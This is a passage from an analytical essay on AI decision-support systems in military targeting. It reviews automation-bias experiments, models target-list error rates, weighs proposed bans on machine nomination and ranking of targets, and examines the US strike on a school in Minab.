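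People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes people who sensibly corrected a mistake, so it doesn't measure bias. With other characteristics held constant, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If they are right, a one-day course on AI might make targeting staff more credulous than no course would.

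This task is more like an air-defence crew's work than an officer's review of a list of names. Wings and tails are visible, and in the easier rounds they were enough to show whether the adviser was right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone warfare in which participants had much worse evidence. The researchers first reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether the symbol had meant enemy or civilian. After a robot gave a random opinion, participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

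When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people, in a laboratory) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people, online). In the laboratory, their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, close to guessing, when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A robot with a human face and voice was barely more persuasive than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

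Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who doubt their own memory and believe their partner is competent have a reason to change their minds. But the robot had not demonstrated its competence, and it had introduced itself as fallible.

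Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. It does share one feature with approving a name on a list, in that participants could look at the returned image for as long as they liked, but it no longer contained the information they needed. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had only seconds, but in the easier rounds that information was on the screen. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that extra time helps little if a reviewer has nothing to check against.

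Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced over-reliance in a study about planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' own experiment, participants gave an answer before hearing the robot's opinion and still deferred to it in most disagreements, so forming a first opinion is probably not enough by itself.

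### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. The estimates are 18 and 8 per cent when counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences in skill and background. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested AI as for one still in testing, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

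Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent right, which is about what guessing would produce. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they did so three years after the public, when AI tools had become more familiar.

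The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. The figure probably overstates distrust by including cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. It seems to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four rounds out of nine, which gives about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the analysis. The advice was correct in only about half of these rounds, so if the count excluded cadets who were already right, a rate of about 45 per cent would mean that cadets almost never took correct advice.

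Distrusting a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The cadets also had no orders telling them how far to trust the AI. If an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues would blame the senior officers responsible rather than the bias of whoever clicks "approve". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they think early reports about Gaza that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the Israeli army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

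The experiments closest to real targeting are the two in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed this gap, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also made people evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

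This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically believe a computer, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. If officers approved 80 per cent of wrong targets from human sources and 70 per cent of those from software, they would trust the software less but still let most of its errors through. Explanations that close this gap in trust help only if they also help officers recognise wrong targets. Otherwise they just lead officers to approve more targets.

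Shereshevsky himself urges caution about relying on a single study. Participants know that researchers are watching, and they have no backlog of several hundred names. Emotions may also matter. According to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments at Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is right, the results may not carry over to the weeks after a massacre.

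The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes 2024 experiments testing software that labels what is on a screen. Participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battles. In an article on realistic simulations, the Centre reports that AI input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. An officer reviewing a name that software has drawn from phone records cannot check it by sight. The researchers warn against assuming that AI input would also make no difference in real battles, and after a pilot study they recommended more tightly controlled experiments.

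People also seem readier to doubt a machine's moral judgments than its factual claims. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, though few people would admit to doing so. But a target list consists mostly of factual claims, such as that a certain man is a fighter, and Holbrook's participants readily accepted claims of that kind.

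### The effect of review on the invented list

The list from the invented district has 2,700 correct names and 970 wrong ones. Suppose reviewers never reject a correct name. If they catch 20 per cent of the wrong names, 22 per cent of the targets they approve are still wrong. If they catch 80 per cent, the figure is 7 per cent.

| Share of wrong names caught | Wrong names approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
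|---|---|---|
| 0% | 970 | 26% |
| 20% | 776 | 22% |
| 50% | 485 | 15% |
| 80% | 194 | 7% |
| 97% | 29 | 1% |

Weak review changes very little. Reviewers would have to catch about 97 per cent of the errors to keep wrong targets to at most one in a hundred.

People who distrust a machine may reject its good suggestions along with the bad ones. If officers reject one name in five at random, they approve 2,160 correct names and 776 wrong ones. This spares 194 people who should never have been on the list, but it also removes 540 fighters, and the share of wrong targets stays at 26 per cent. General distrust like that in the Israeli experiment makes a list more accurate only if officers reject wrong names at a higher rate than correct ones.

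Better software may also make reviewers worse at catching mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an improved system lists only 300 wrong names, but reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 20 per cent of the wrong names instead of 80 per cent. They would approve 240 wrong names, more than the 194 that careful reviewers approved from the worse list.

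### Errors that the reviewer shares

A second source helps because it is unlikely to be wrong about the same person. The software in the invented district wrongly flags one civilian in a hundred. If an informant also wrongly accused one in a hundred, and his errors were independent of the software's, both would be wrong about one civilian in 10,000, or about ten people in the district instead of 970. But if the informant got his names from somebody who had seen the software's list, he would confirm all 970.

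Phones can cause the same problem. Blanchard and Bruun describe a system called Where's Daddy?, reportedly used by Israel, that uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. If a fighter has given his phone to his brother, one program could use the phone's records to list its user as a fighter, and another could find the phone at the brother's house. An officer may think that two systems have confirmed the target, although both relied on the same phone and identified the wrong man.

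According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether the information came from human analysts or from machines. A commander who reads three such reports may have no way of knowing whether they all rely on the same source.

Suppose that half of the 970 wrong names come from errors that also affect everything else in the file. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the other half approve 582 wrong names, and 18 per cent of approved targets are wrong instead of 7. Even if they catch all of the other half, 485 wrong names remain, or 15 per cent of approved targets. Spending more time on each file would not catch these. The army would need a different source, such as an analyst who had watched the house without seeing the score. Something similar may have happened with the school in Minab, if several people reviewed the target but all relied on the same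 outdated record.

Whether an attack is lawful can depend on a technical or tactical detail, such as who has the phone. Shared errors about such details therefore also complicate a common hope for military AI. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal as software handling these details so that people have more time for higher-level choices, such as ensuring that attacks are lawful.

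### Direct and indirect harm

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the direct harm of autonomous weapons from the indirect harm of decision support. This distinction depends on the reviewer, because bad advice harms nobody until a person acts on it. The precautions therefore differ. For autonomous weapons, people mostly set limits beforehand on targets, area and duration, or keep a way to switch the weapon off. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun say that precautions must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. They add that bad advice may result from a design choice rather than anyone's error. One example would be a screen that shows a score but hides the evidence.

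Some critics think the two paths become the same at high speed, because an officer with seconds for each target will approve whatever appears. Dorsey and Bo also list speed among the things that can distort oversight. For the invented list, the critics' claim means that the officer catches a smaller share of the errors as the pace rises, and eventually none.

Whether approving a machine's list counts as a human decision depends on what the reviewer has to check. The West Point cadets had ten seconds or less to classify an aircraft, but they rarely followed wrong advice when its visible features were enough to identify it. An officer who approves attacks on tanks in clear video might also need only seconds. Nobody can establish in seconds that a man belongs to an armed group. If the reviewer checks only that the target is male, as one Israeli officer described, approval removes women from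 the list but leaves every wrongly listed man on it, and the machine's mistakes about those men lead to harm as directly as they would with an autonomous weapon.

A fast campaign need not mean hasty approval, however. Admiral Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, said that AI can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. An army could use the time saved for review instead of for more targets.

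Habit can have the same effect as speed. Horowitz and Kahn describe two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003 as a mixture of machine and human failures. An automated aid made an error, and the organisation's established practice was to default to the automatic settings, so the machine's mistakes could go uncorrected even though people were present.

Human approval of a list differs from full autonomy even when reviewers catch no errors. An army that discovers a fault in the list can stop approving names before the next strike, but it may be unable to recall an autonomous weapon that is already searching for targets. Approval also identifies someone who can answer for the attack.

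In other respects, careless approval can be worse than autonomy. A drone allowed to attack trucks along ten kilometres of road for an hour can hit only what it finds there, while a list can cover a whole country and supply an army with targets for weeks. A ban on full autonomy would forbid the drone and permit the list, even though the commander who studied the road and set the drone's limits may have exercised more judgement over its attacks than an officer who approves her thousandth name on the basis of a score.

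## Prioritisation as the line

If an officer can approve a target after only glancing at its score, requiring human approval protects very little. Several campaign groups have therefore asked states to stop machines from proposing or ranking targets. Their proposals differ more than their slogans suggest, and three hypothetical targets help show how.

- *A radar site.* Software finds an enemy air-defence radar in satellite images, proposes it as a target and places it third on a list of forty, because it threatens aircraft due to fly that night.
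- *A named commander.* Intelligence officers have followed a brigade commander for months and have nominated him. Software estimates his importance and moves him to the top of the list.
- *An unnamed man.* Software flags a phone whose use resembles that of known fighters' phones. Nobody knows the owner's name. The software proposes him as a target and ranks him 212th.

### Four rules

A ban on machine ranking would forbid software to set the order in which staff examine or strike targets. Officers would have to decide for themselves where the radar and the commander belong in that order. Software could still propose targets, so the unnamed man would stay on the list solely because the software put him there, and officers working without the software's ranking might reach him sooner.

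*A ban on machine nomination* would forbid software to propose any target, but would let it rank targets that people had proposed. The commander would stay at the top. The software could not propose the unnamed man. But it could report a radar at certain coordinates, and an officer could then propose attacking it, which is a small step in wartime.

*A people-only ban* would forbid software from nominating or ranking people but allow it to do both for objects. Nothing would change for the radar. Officers would have to rank the commander themselves, and the unnamed man would appear on the list only if a person put him there.

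The *primary-basis rule* would let software propose and rank all three targets but restrict the grounds for attacking them. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement the British campaign group published in March 2026, calls for rules to prevent AI-driven systems "from serving as the primary basis for life and death decisions". The army could attack the radar once an analyst had recognised it in the image, and the commander because months of intelligence work support the attack. It could not attack the unnamed man until somebody found substantial evidence besides his score.

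| Rule | Radar site | Named commander | Unnamed man |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine ranking | Software may list it, staff decide its place | Staff decide his place | Software may list him, staff decide his place |
| No machine nomination | A person must propose it, software may rank it | No change | Software may not propose him |
| Neither for people | No change | Staff decide his place | Software may neither propose nor rank him |
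| No machine output as primary basis | Attack possible once an analyst confirms it | Attack possible | No attack without substantial other evidence |

Until such rules exist, Article 36 wants states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations. This is close to a nomination ban and would cover the radar too. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, calls for a moratorium on AI "as the basis for targeting decisions". Because the moratorium would end once states had met certain conditions, such as making systems traceable and keeping them slow enough for users to follow, it is not a red line in the strict sense.

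Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which 137 organisations and dozens of Google employees signed in June 2026, goes furthest. It calls on states to halt all use of AI in military targeting, and rejects the idea that a human in the loop or built-in guardrails could currently make such use acceptable. On its natural reading, this would also forbid much of the analysis done before a target is nominated.

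### The meaning of "primary"

The primary-basis rule has two possible readings, which give different results. In the invented district, a man on the strict list is 74 per cent likely to be a fighter. If an independent informant as accurate as the software also names him, the figure rises to 99.6 per cent, because both sources would name 2,430 fighters but only about ten other people.

If "primary" means the larger share of the evidence, the army may attack him, because the software supplied only half. If it means that the other evidence must justify the attack by itself, the army may not, because on the informant's word alone there is a one-in-four chance that he is a civilian. Article 36 does not say which it means. The stricter reading is easier to apply. An officer sets aside the software's output and asks whether the rest of the file would justify the attack. This reading would also protect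 some people who are almost certainly fighters. Its defenders can answer that the 99.6 per cent figure depends on the two sources being independent, which officers often cannot know.

Existing law already requires attackers to verify their targets. Wolf treats verification measures as particularly crucial in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, because many of these systems appear to help select targets and may contribute to attacks on civilians. But the law requires only what is feasible, so an army short of time can claim that a brief check was all it could do, an excuse the primary-basis rule would remove.

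### What the approver cannot see

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at Aberdeen, objects to machine nomination on legal grounds. She starts from the rule that a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses his protection only while he does so. A farmer may be a lawful target while he is planting a roadside bomb in the morning, and a protected civilian by the time he is selling vegetables. To judge his status, an officer needs to know what the farmer is doing, when, and in what circumstances.

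Villar accepts software that displays what sensors have gathered. An officer who sees the farmer's movements on a map, a photograph and a transcript of his calls can interpret them herself. Villar objects to software that generates "target profiles", by which she means recommended targets, not the sets of features a weapon searches for. Such software picks out the features it treats as relevant and finds people who share them. The officer then has only to authorise the target, without seeing the circumstances she would need to judge the software's conclusion.

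She also distinguishes rules that programmers wrote from rules that software has learned. If analysts decided that sharing a chat group with a known member is worth 40 points, an officer can read the rule and say it is a bad one. A learned rule may rest on combinations of features that nobody chose and that are legally irrelevant.

Villar concludes that a human in the loop can make machine targeting look legitimate without making it careful. But her argument assumes that the recommendation replaces the evidence, and software could show both. Even then, an officer might read the photographs and transcripts in light of the machine's conclusion. Wood and colleagues similarly warn that the way a system presents a recommendation may predispose people to accept it. Experiments on automation bias give this worry only mixed support. Villar does not call for a ban. Her best-supported claim is that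 the approver must see the evidence, but this does not show that software must never nominate targets.

### Ranking decides who dies

One argument for drawing the line at ranking is that when reviewers are scarce, a person's rank can affect his risk more than the review does. For example, the man who repairs phones is on the list of 3,670 names by mistake. Reviewers have time to check only the top 600, they catch half of the errors they see, and the army attacks nobody without review. If the software ranks him 40th, he has an even chance of becoming an approved target. If it ranks him 3,000th, nobody reviews his file and he is not attacked. A person approves every strike in both cases.

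The effect reverses if the army intends to attack everyone on the list. Reviewers who tire as they work down it will then check the names at the top carefully and only glance at those at the bottom.

The ranking also reflects what its designers chose to measure. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that a system may put eliminating enemy fighters above avoiding harm to civilians. A system that ranked men by seniority and by how easily the army could find them would put a commander asleep at home with his children above the same commander in a bunker. Philosophers have long argued about the "naked soldier", whom an enemy catches bathing and may lawfully shoot. Wood and Rebera point to work that extends the puzzle to AI. Software that scores targets higher when they are easier to attack would put him near the top, for a reason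 many soldiers would find shameful.

All of this would also be true of a ranking that a tired major drew up by hand. The argument shows that ranking targets is a serious moral decision, but a ban on machine ranking also needs the premise that only people should make such decisions. The arguments from dignity and responsibility support that premise most convincingly when the targets are people listed because of a score, and give it little support when the target is a radar.

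### Objections to the line

Armed forces ranked targets by rule long before they had AI. Building target lists is a standard phase in the doctrines that Blanchard and Bruun summarise. Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when these systems used elaborate decision trees. If it was acceptable for a staff to rank air defences above command posts, it is hard to see why a computer may not apply the same ranking.

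A defender of the line can reply that the old practice has a poor record. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* traces the habit of targeting by numbers to the Vietnam War, when American commanders treated body counts as a measure of success and so gave their units a reason to count dead villagers as enemy soldiers. A better reply, using Villar's distinction, is that anyone on the staff can read "air defences first" and dispute it, but nobody can dispute a learned score in the same way. This reply supports only a narrower rule against rankings whose grounds people cannot inspect. That rule would allow a computer to apply the staff's own written priorities.

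Ranking can also save lives. Suppose an army can bomb only five of twenty equally valuable fuel depots. Its planners expect an attack to kill an average of 0.2 civilians at each of five depots, two at each of ten others, and six at each of the last five. Bombing five depots at random would kill about 13 civilians on average, while bombing the five where the fewest deaths are expected would kill one. The First Additional Protocol already requires attackers who can choose between objectives of similar military value to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Software that ranked thousands of targets in this way would help an army obey this rule, but a general ban on machine ranking would forbid such software.

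Article 36 answers that benefits in hypothetical scenarios should not outweigh the harm people have suffered in real wars, where it sees more attacks and little human evaluation. The depots are hypothetical, and a small change to the example supports this reply. If software lets the same staff prepare fifteen attacks instead of five, and the army has enough bombs, attacking the fifteen least dangerous depots would kill 21 civilians, more than attacking five chosen blindly. The benefit of prioritisation therefore depends on whether the army holds the number of attacks steady. But the extra deaths come from the extra attacks, so limiting the number of attacks would address the problem more directly than banning prioritisation.

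If the American corps that used Maven to do the work of 2,000 people with 20 lost the software, it could not find the other 1,980 people in a week. It might work through targets in the order they came in, attack from old lists, or shell a whole area because it could not choose among the buildings. Any of these could kill more civilians than following a mediocre ranking.

One reply is that an army that cannot check its targets should attack fewer of them. Human Rights Watch adds that an army that shortened its own decision time by choosing a faster method cannot legally use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This is persuasive for a planned air campaign, where the attacker sets the pace, but much less so for troops under bombardment, who did not choose the hurry and must decide within minutes which enemy guns to hit first. In Estonia in 2025, the British army tested ASGARD,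 a system that it said cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. Troops under bombardment would have good reason to want it. Striking the unnamed man with the suspicious phone is seldom as urgent.

The hardest objection to drafting the rule is that sorting, filtering and ranking shade into each other. Suppose a planner sorts her list by date, hides everything more than 20 kilometres from the front, sets an alert for missile launchers and then asks for the ten most important entries. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir advertises this kind of alert for its MetaConstellation platform. Blanchard and Bruun class filtering and flagging as description rather than recommendation, but a filter that leaves fifty entries on the screen determines what she examines, just as a ranking would. Israel has reportedly compared Gospel to a glorified Excel sheet, and a carelessly worded ban might also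 cover ordinary spreadsheet software.

A usable line would depend on whose judgement determines the ranking. It would allow software to sort targets by the grades officers gave them for importance. It would forbid ranking people by the software's own estimates of how likely they are to be fighters, or how senior they are, because staff who follow that ranking are acting on the software's judgement. The line is imperfect, because it would also forbid a list of sheds sorted by how many trucks the software counted in each. Few people would object to that list, which is a reason to limit the ban to estimates about people.

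American diplomats would resist any of these lines. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, they have opposed fixed thresholds in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that AI may assist as long as humans keep full responsibility for lethal decisions. That view leaves even less room for a ban on software that only recommends. But a general can truthfully accept responsibility for a thousand strikes on men whose files nobody opened, so keeping humans responsible does not ensure that anyone has thought about each attack.

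### Nomination or prioritisation

If a line can be drawn at only one of the two steps, nomination is the better place for it. In the commander's case, people compiled the list and had already judged everyone on it a lawful target. If software then ranks the wrong man first, the army attacks one lawful target before another. That can matter a great deal to the targets' neighbours, but it is a smaller wrong than putting a phone repairer on the list. A ban on ranking alone would leave the phone repairer on the list.

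Wood and colleagues give a related reason. Software that processes intelligence takes over some analytical work, whereas software that nominates targets may let people hand over the "morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets". They add that both kinds of software can make the same mistakes. But if intelligence software wrongly reports that a man is a fighter, somebody must still propose killing him, a step that nominating software takes itself.

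An army could evade a nomination ban, but not a ranking ban, by renaming the step. The Israeli military already says that Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. If analysts turn nearly every suggestion into a target, the software is still nominating targets in practice. The primary-basis rule is harder to evade this way, because it depends on the evidence for the attack, whatever the list is called. However, the software would still direct attention under this rule, because staff who needed independent evidence for every attack would look for it first among the men the software had ranked highest.

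A nomination ban also has to cover the cut-off, because a score with a cut-off is already a ranking. Otherwise software could rank all 100,000 inhabitants of the district and leave an officer to formally nominate the first fifty.

### People and objects

For autonomous weapons, the *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022), a position paper from the global campaign Stop Killer Robots, draws the same line between people and objects as the ICRC does. The campaign has since extended its work to decision support, but governments have moved more slowly. In August 2026, it was still asking them to take up a ban on anti-personnel systems (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The Geneva expert group was not discussing such a ban even for weapons that can attack without human approval.

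For target lists, the distinction between objects and people reflects two differences. An air-defence radar is military equipment wherever it stands, but whether a man is a lawful target can depend on what he did that morning. Scoring a man may also demean him, a concern that does not arise with a radar.

The match is loose, though. Under humanitarian law, an object can become a military objective through its nature or its use, among other things. The radar is military by nature, while a school bus becomes a target only if fighters use it. Viveros Álvarez describes how a system that had learned from one such bus, or one ambulance, might treat all of them as legitimate targets. Using software to nominate buses involves the same sort of guess as using it to nominate men by their phones. A uniformed soldier in a trench is more like the radar, since anyone can see what he is. The risk of error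 therefore depends more on whether the target is visibly military than on whether it is a person.

A ban that covers only people would also be easy to evade, because software could nominate a person's home instead. Viveros Álvarez imagines a system that traces the associates of enemy commanders through their social media contacts and the places they visit, then recommends bombing the building where they live, so that the target is formally an object. Press reports that list suspected militants' family homes among Gospel's target categories suggest that the example is plausible. The ban would therefore have to treat a building as a person whenever the reason for attacking it is who is inside. Software could then still propose a tunnel or a radar, even with a crew on duty there, but it could not propose a block of flats because a man living there had changed his phone three times.

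## Intelligence analysis as the line

If software were banned from nominating targets, it could not propose a phone repairman as a target, but it could still report that he is probably a fighter. An officer who then nominates him because of that report obeys the ban but adds almost no judgement of her own. Some campaigners therefore want to limit the analysis itself. Such a limit would cover far more software than one on full autonomy or target prioritisation, including software that helps armies avoid killing civilians.

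### How analysis settles later choices

Before the targeting officer reads that eleven military trucks are in the middle shed, other people have decided most of what she can know about the depot. Sensors go where earlier analysis has raised suspicion. The drone photographs the yard every day because somebody thinks the enemy uses it, but nobody watches the surrounding streets as closely. The general result is that militaries hold more data than ever about enemy forces and know comparatively little about civilians, according to Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former employee of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

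Analysts or software also decide which records describe the same person or place. If a program merges the records of a grocer and a fighter who have the same name, it attributes the fighter's phone calls to the grocer. If it makes the opposite mistake and keeps two records of the same building separate, a correction to one never reaches the other.

Somebody then attaches a label such as "vehicle depot", which may rest on a photograph from last week or an informant's remark from ten years ago. The label looks the same on the screen in both cases, and people can go on using it long after the evidence is out of date.

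Summaries lose information too. If the commander's one-page file leaves out the forty people who work in the sheds by day, she has no reason to insist on a night attack. When a language model condenses 300 reports into that page, staff can check each statement against the reports, but they would have to read all 300 to find out what the model left out.

Analysis also determines what goes on the no-strike list. In the American planning process that Defense One describes, one intelligence directorate builds both the database of possible targets and the no-strike lists of buildings such as schools. A school mislabelled as a barracks may therefore enter the database as a target and be left off the no-strike list, and a program that compares the two will find no conflict.

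### Pattern-of-life analysis and signature strikes

In *pattern-of-life analysis*, analysts watch a person or place long enough to learn its routine. This is how they learned that the workers at the depot leave before ten at night. They can also use it to guess who somebody is. A man who visits certain houses and travels at odd hours may be a courier for an armed group or a midwife's driver.

The United States relied on such guesses in its *signature strikes*, which it began in Pakistan around 2008 and later carried out in Yemen. It attacked people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour matched a "signature" of militants. Critics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers. In March 2011 a drone strike on a gathering at Datta Khel in Pakistan killed about 40 people. Local witnesses said most of them were there to settle a dispute over a mine,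 while American officials maintained that the group had behaved like militants.

According to Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, signature strikes sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. The essay warns that AI trained on records of those campaigns could repeat their mistakes, just as a system trained on data that labels rescue workers as fighters will flag more rescue workers. It also claims that targeting software already contains such errors, but it names no system trained on these records.

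People can misread patterns of behaviour without software. In August 2021, American analysts followed a car in Kabul for about eight hours and mistook an aid worker's errands for a bomber's preparations. The resulting strike killed ten civilians, including the aid worker. A rule about machines would not have prevented this error, which came from inferring a man's intentions from his movements. Software allows the same inference on a larger scale, because a program can compare the habits of everyone in a district, while analysts can follow only a few cars.

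### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of how this happened, drawing on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

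Published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview about an investigation by Drop Site News, gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. United Nations investigators attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* puts 22 of these in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab, matching WBOI's figure. Iranian state media say 168, and Defense One gives 175. The highest figure, nearly 200, comes from a June article in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

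Most counts of the children killed range from 120 to 123. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources close to the Iranian government had confirmed any numbers (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Drop Site has since interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, so the evidence that schoolchildren were massacred no longer depends on officials, but there is still no final count.

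The building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next to it. A New York Times analysis cited in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* found that a fence had separated the two by 2016. Satellite images reviewed for the Los Angeles Times article suggest that separate walls and entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still placed the building inside the base.

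In 2019 at least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but it had no link to the official database from which the US military develops targets. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody corrected the database entry.

A later review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have caught the error, but nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams, and the one at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the Iran campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials blame the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this building. But *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing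 150*, by Stewart and Ali, reported within days that the playground was visible in commercial satellite images and that the school had its own website.

The UN investigators also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that it had not adequately verified, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If they are right, correcting the database would have removed only one of the reasons for the attack. Planners would then have had to decide whether killing one commander could justify bombing a school.

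The investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They believe that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the United States acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

### AI's part, and the unreleased investigation

Staff entered the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials say some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They do not know why the personnel expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to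 blame.

None of these accounts claims that a model classified an image of the school as a base. Early reports blamed a "Claude-based system", but Forecast International considers this a misunderstanding of Claude's limited role in Maven. The best-supported criticism of AI is therefore that people relied on software to catch a mistake that it may not have been designed to detect.

More precise answers would require the Pentagon's report. Centcom's commander ordered the investigation in March and appointed a general from outside the command, who submitted his findings in April. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while Pentagon spokespeople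 still called it ongoing.

The Straits Times reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since the elections. In late November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed an Iranian claim that Tehran had begun legal action in the United States and four European countries (*Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike*, 2026).

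### Old data and speed

Officials, satellite images and the UN findings support the conclusion that planners used an outdated record. The claim that speed prevented anyone from correcting it is a weaker inference. The defence analyst Vincent Carchidi made it in two versions of the same article. In the Forecast International version, he called Centcom's apparent failure to validate the data "somewhat speculative", and concluded from it that speed had overwhelmed verification. In the Defense One version, he drew the same conclusion without that caveat.

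Some evidence supports the inference. The officials say the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. With more time, a planner might have checked a recent satellite image.

But the record had been wrong for about nine years when the missiles hit. People reviewed the building several times in peacetime and did not correct the entry. More time would not have helped a planner who spent it rereading the same database. Speed can explain why nobody made a final check, but not why the database was wrong or why the analyst's remark did not lead to a correction. To judge how much speed mattered, investigators would need to know how long staff spent on this file, and whether staff also got new images for the files they spent more time on.

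Faster attacks can increase the harm from outdated data even if they don't prevent anyone from correcting it. Suppose a database lists 10,000 military sites, and each year one in 500 passes into civilian use without anyone noticing. After eight years, about 160 entries are wrong. An army that attacks 100 sites chosen at random will hit one or two civilian sites, while a faster army that attacks 1,000 using the same database will hit about 16.

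### Which line would have stopped the strike

A ban on full autonomy would have made no difference, since American policy required people to select every target and nothing suggests that they failed to do so here.

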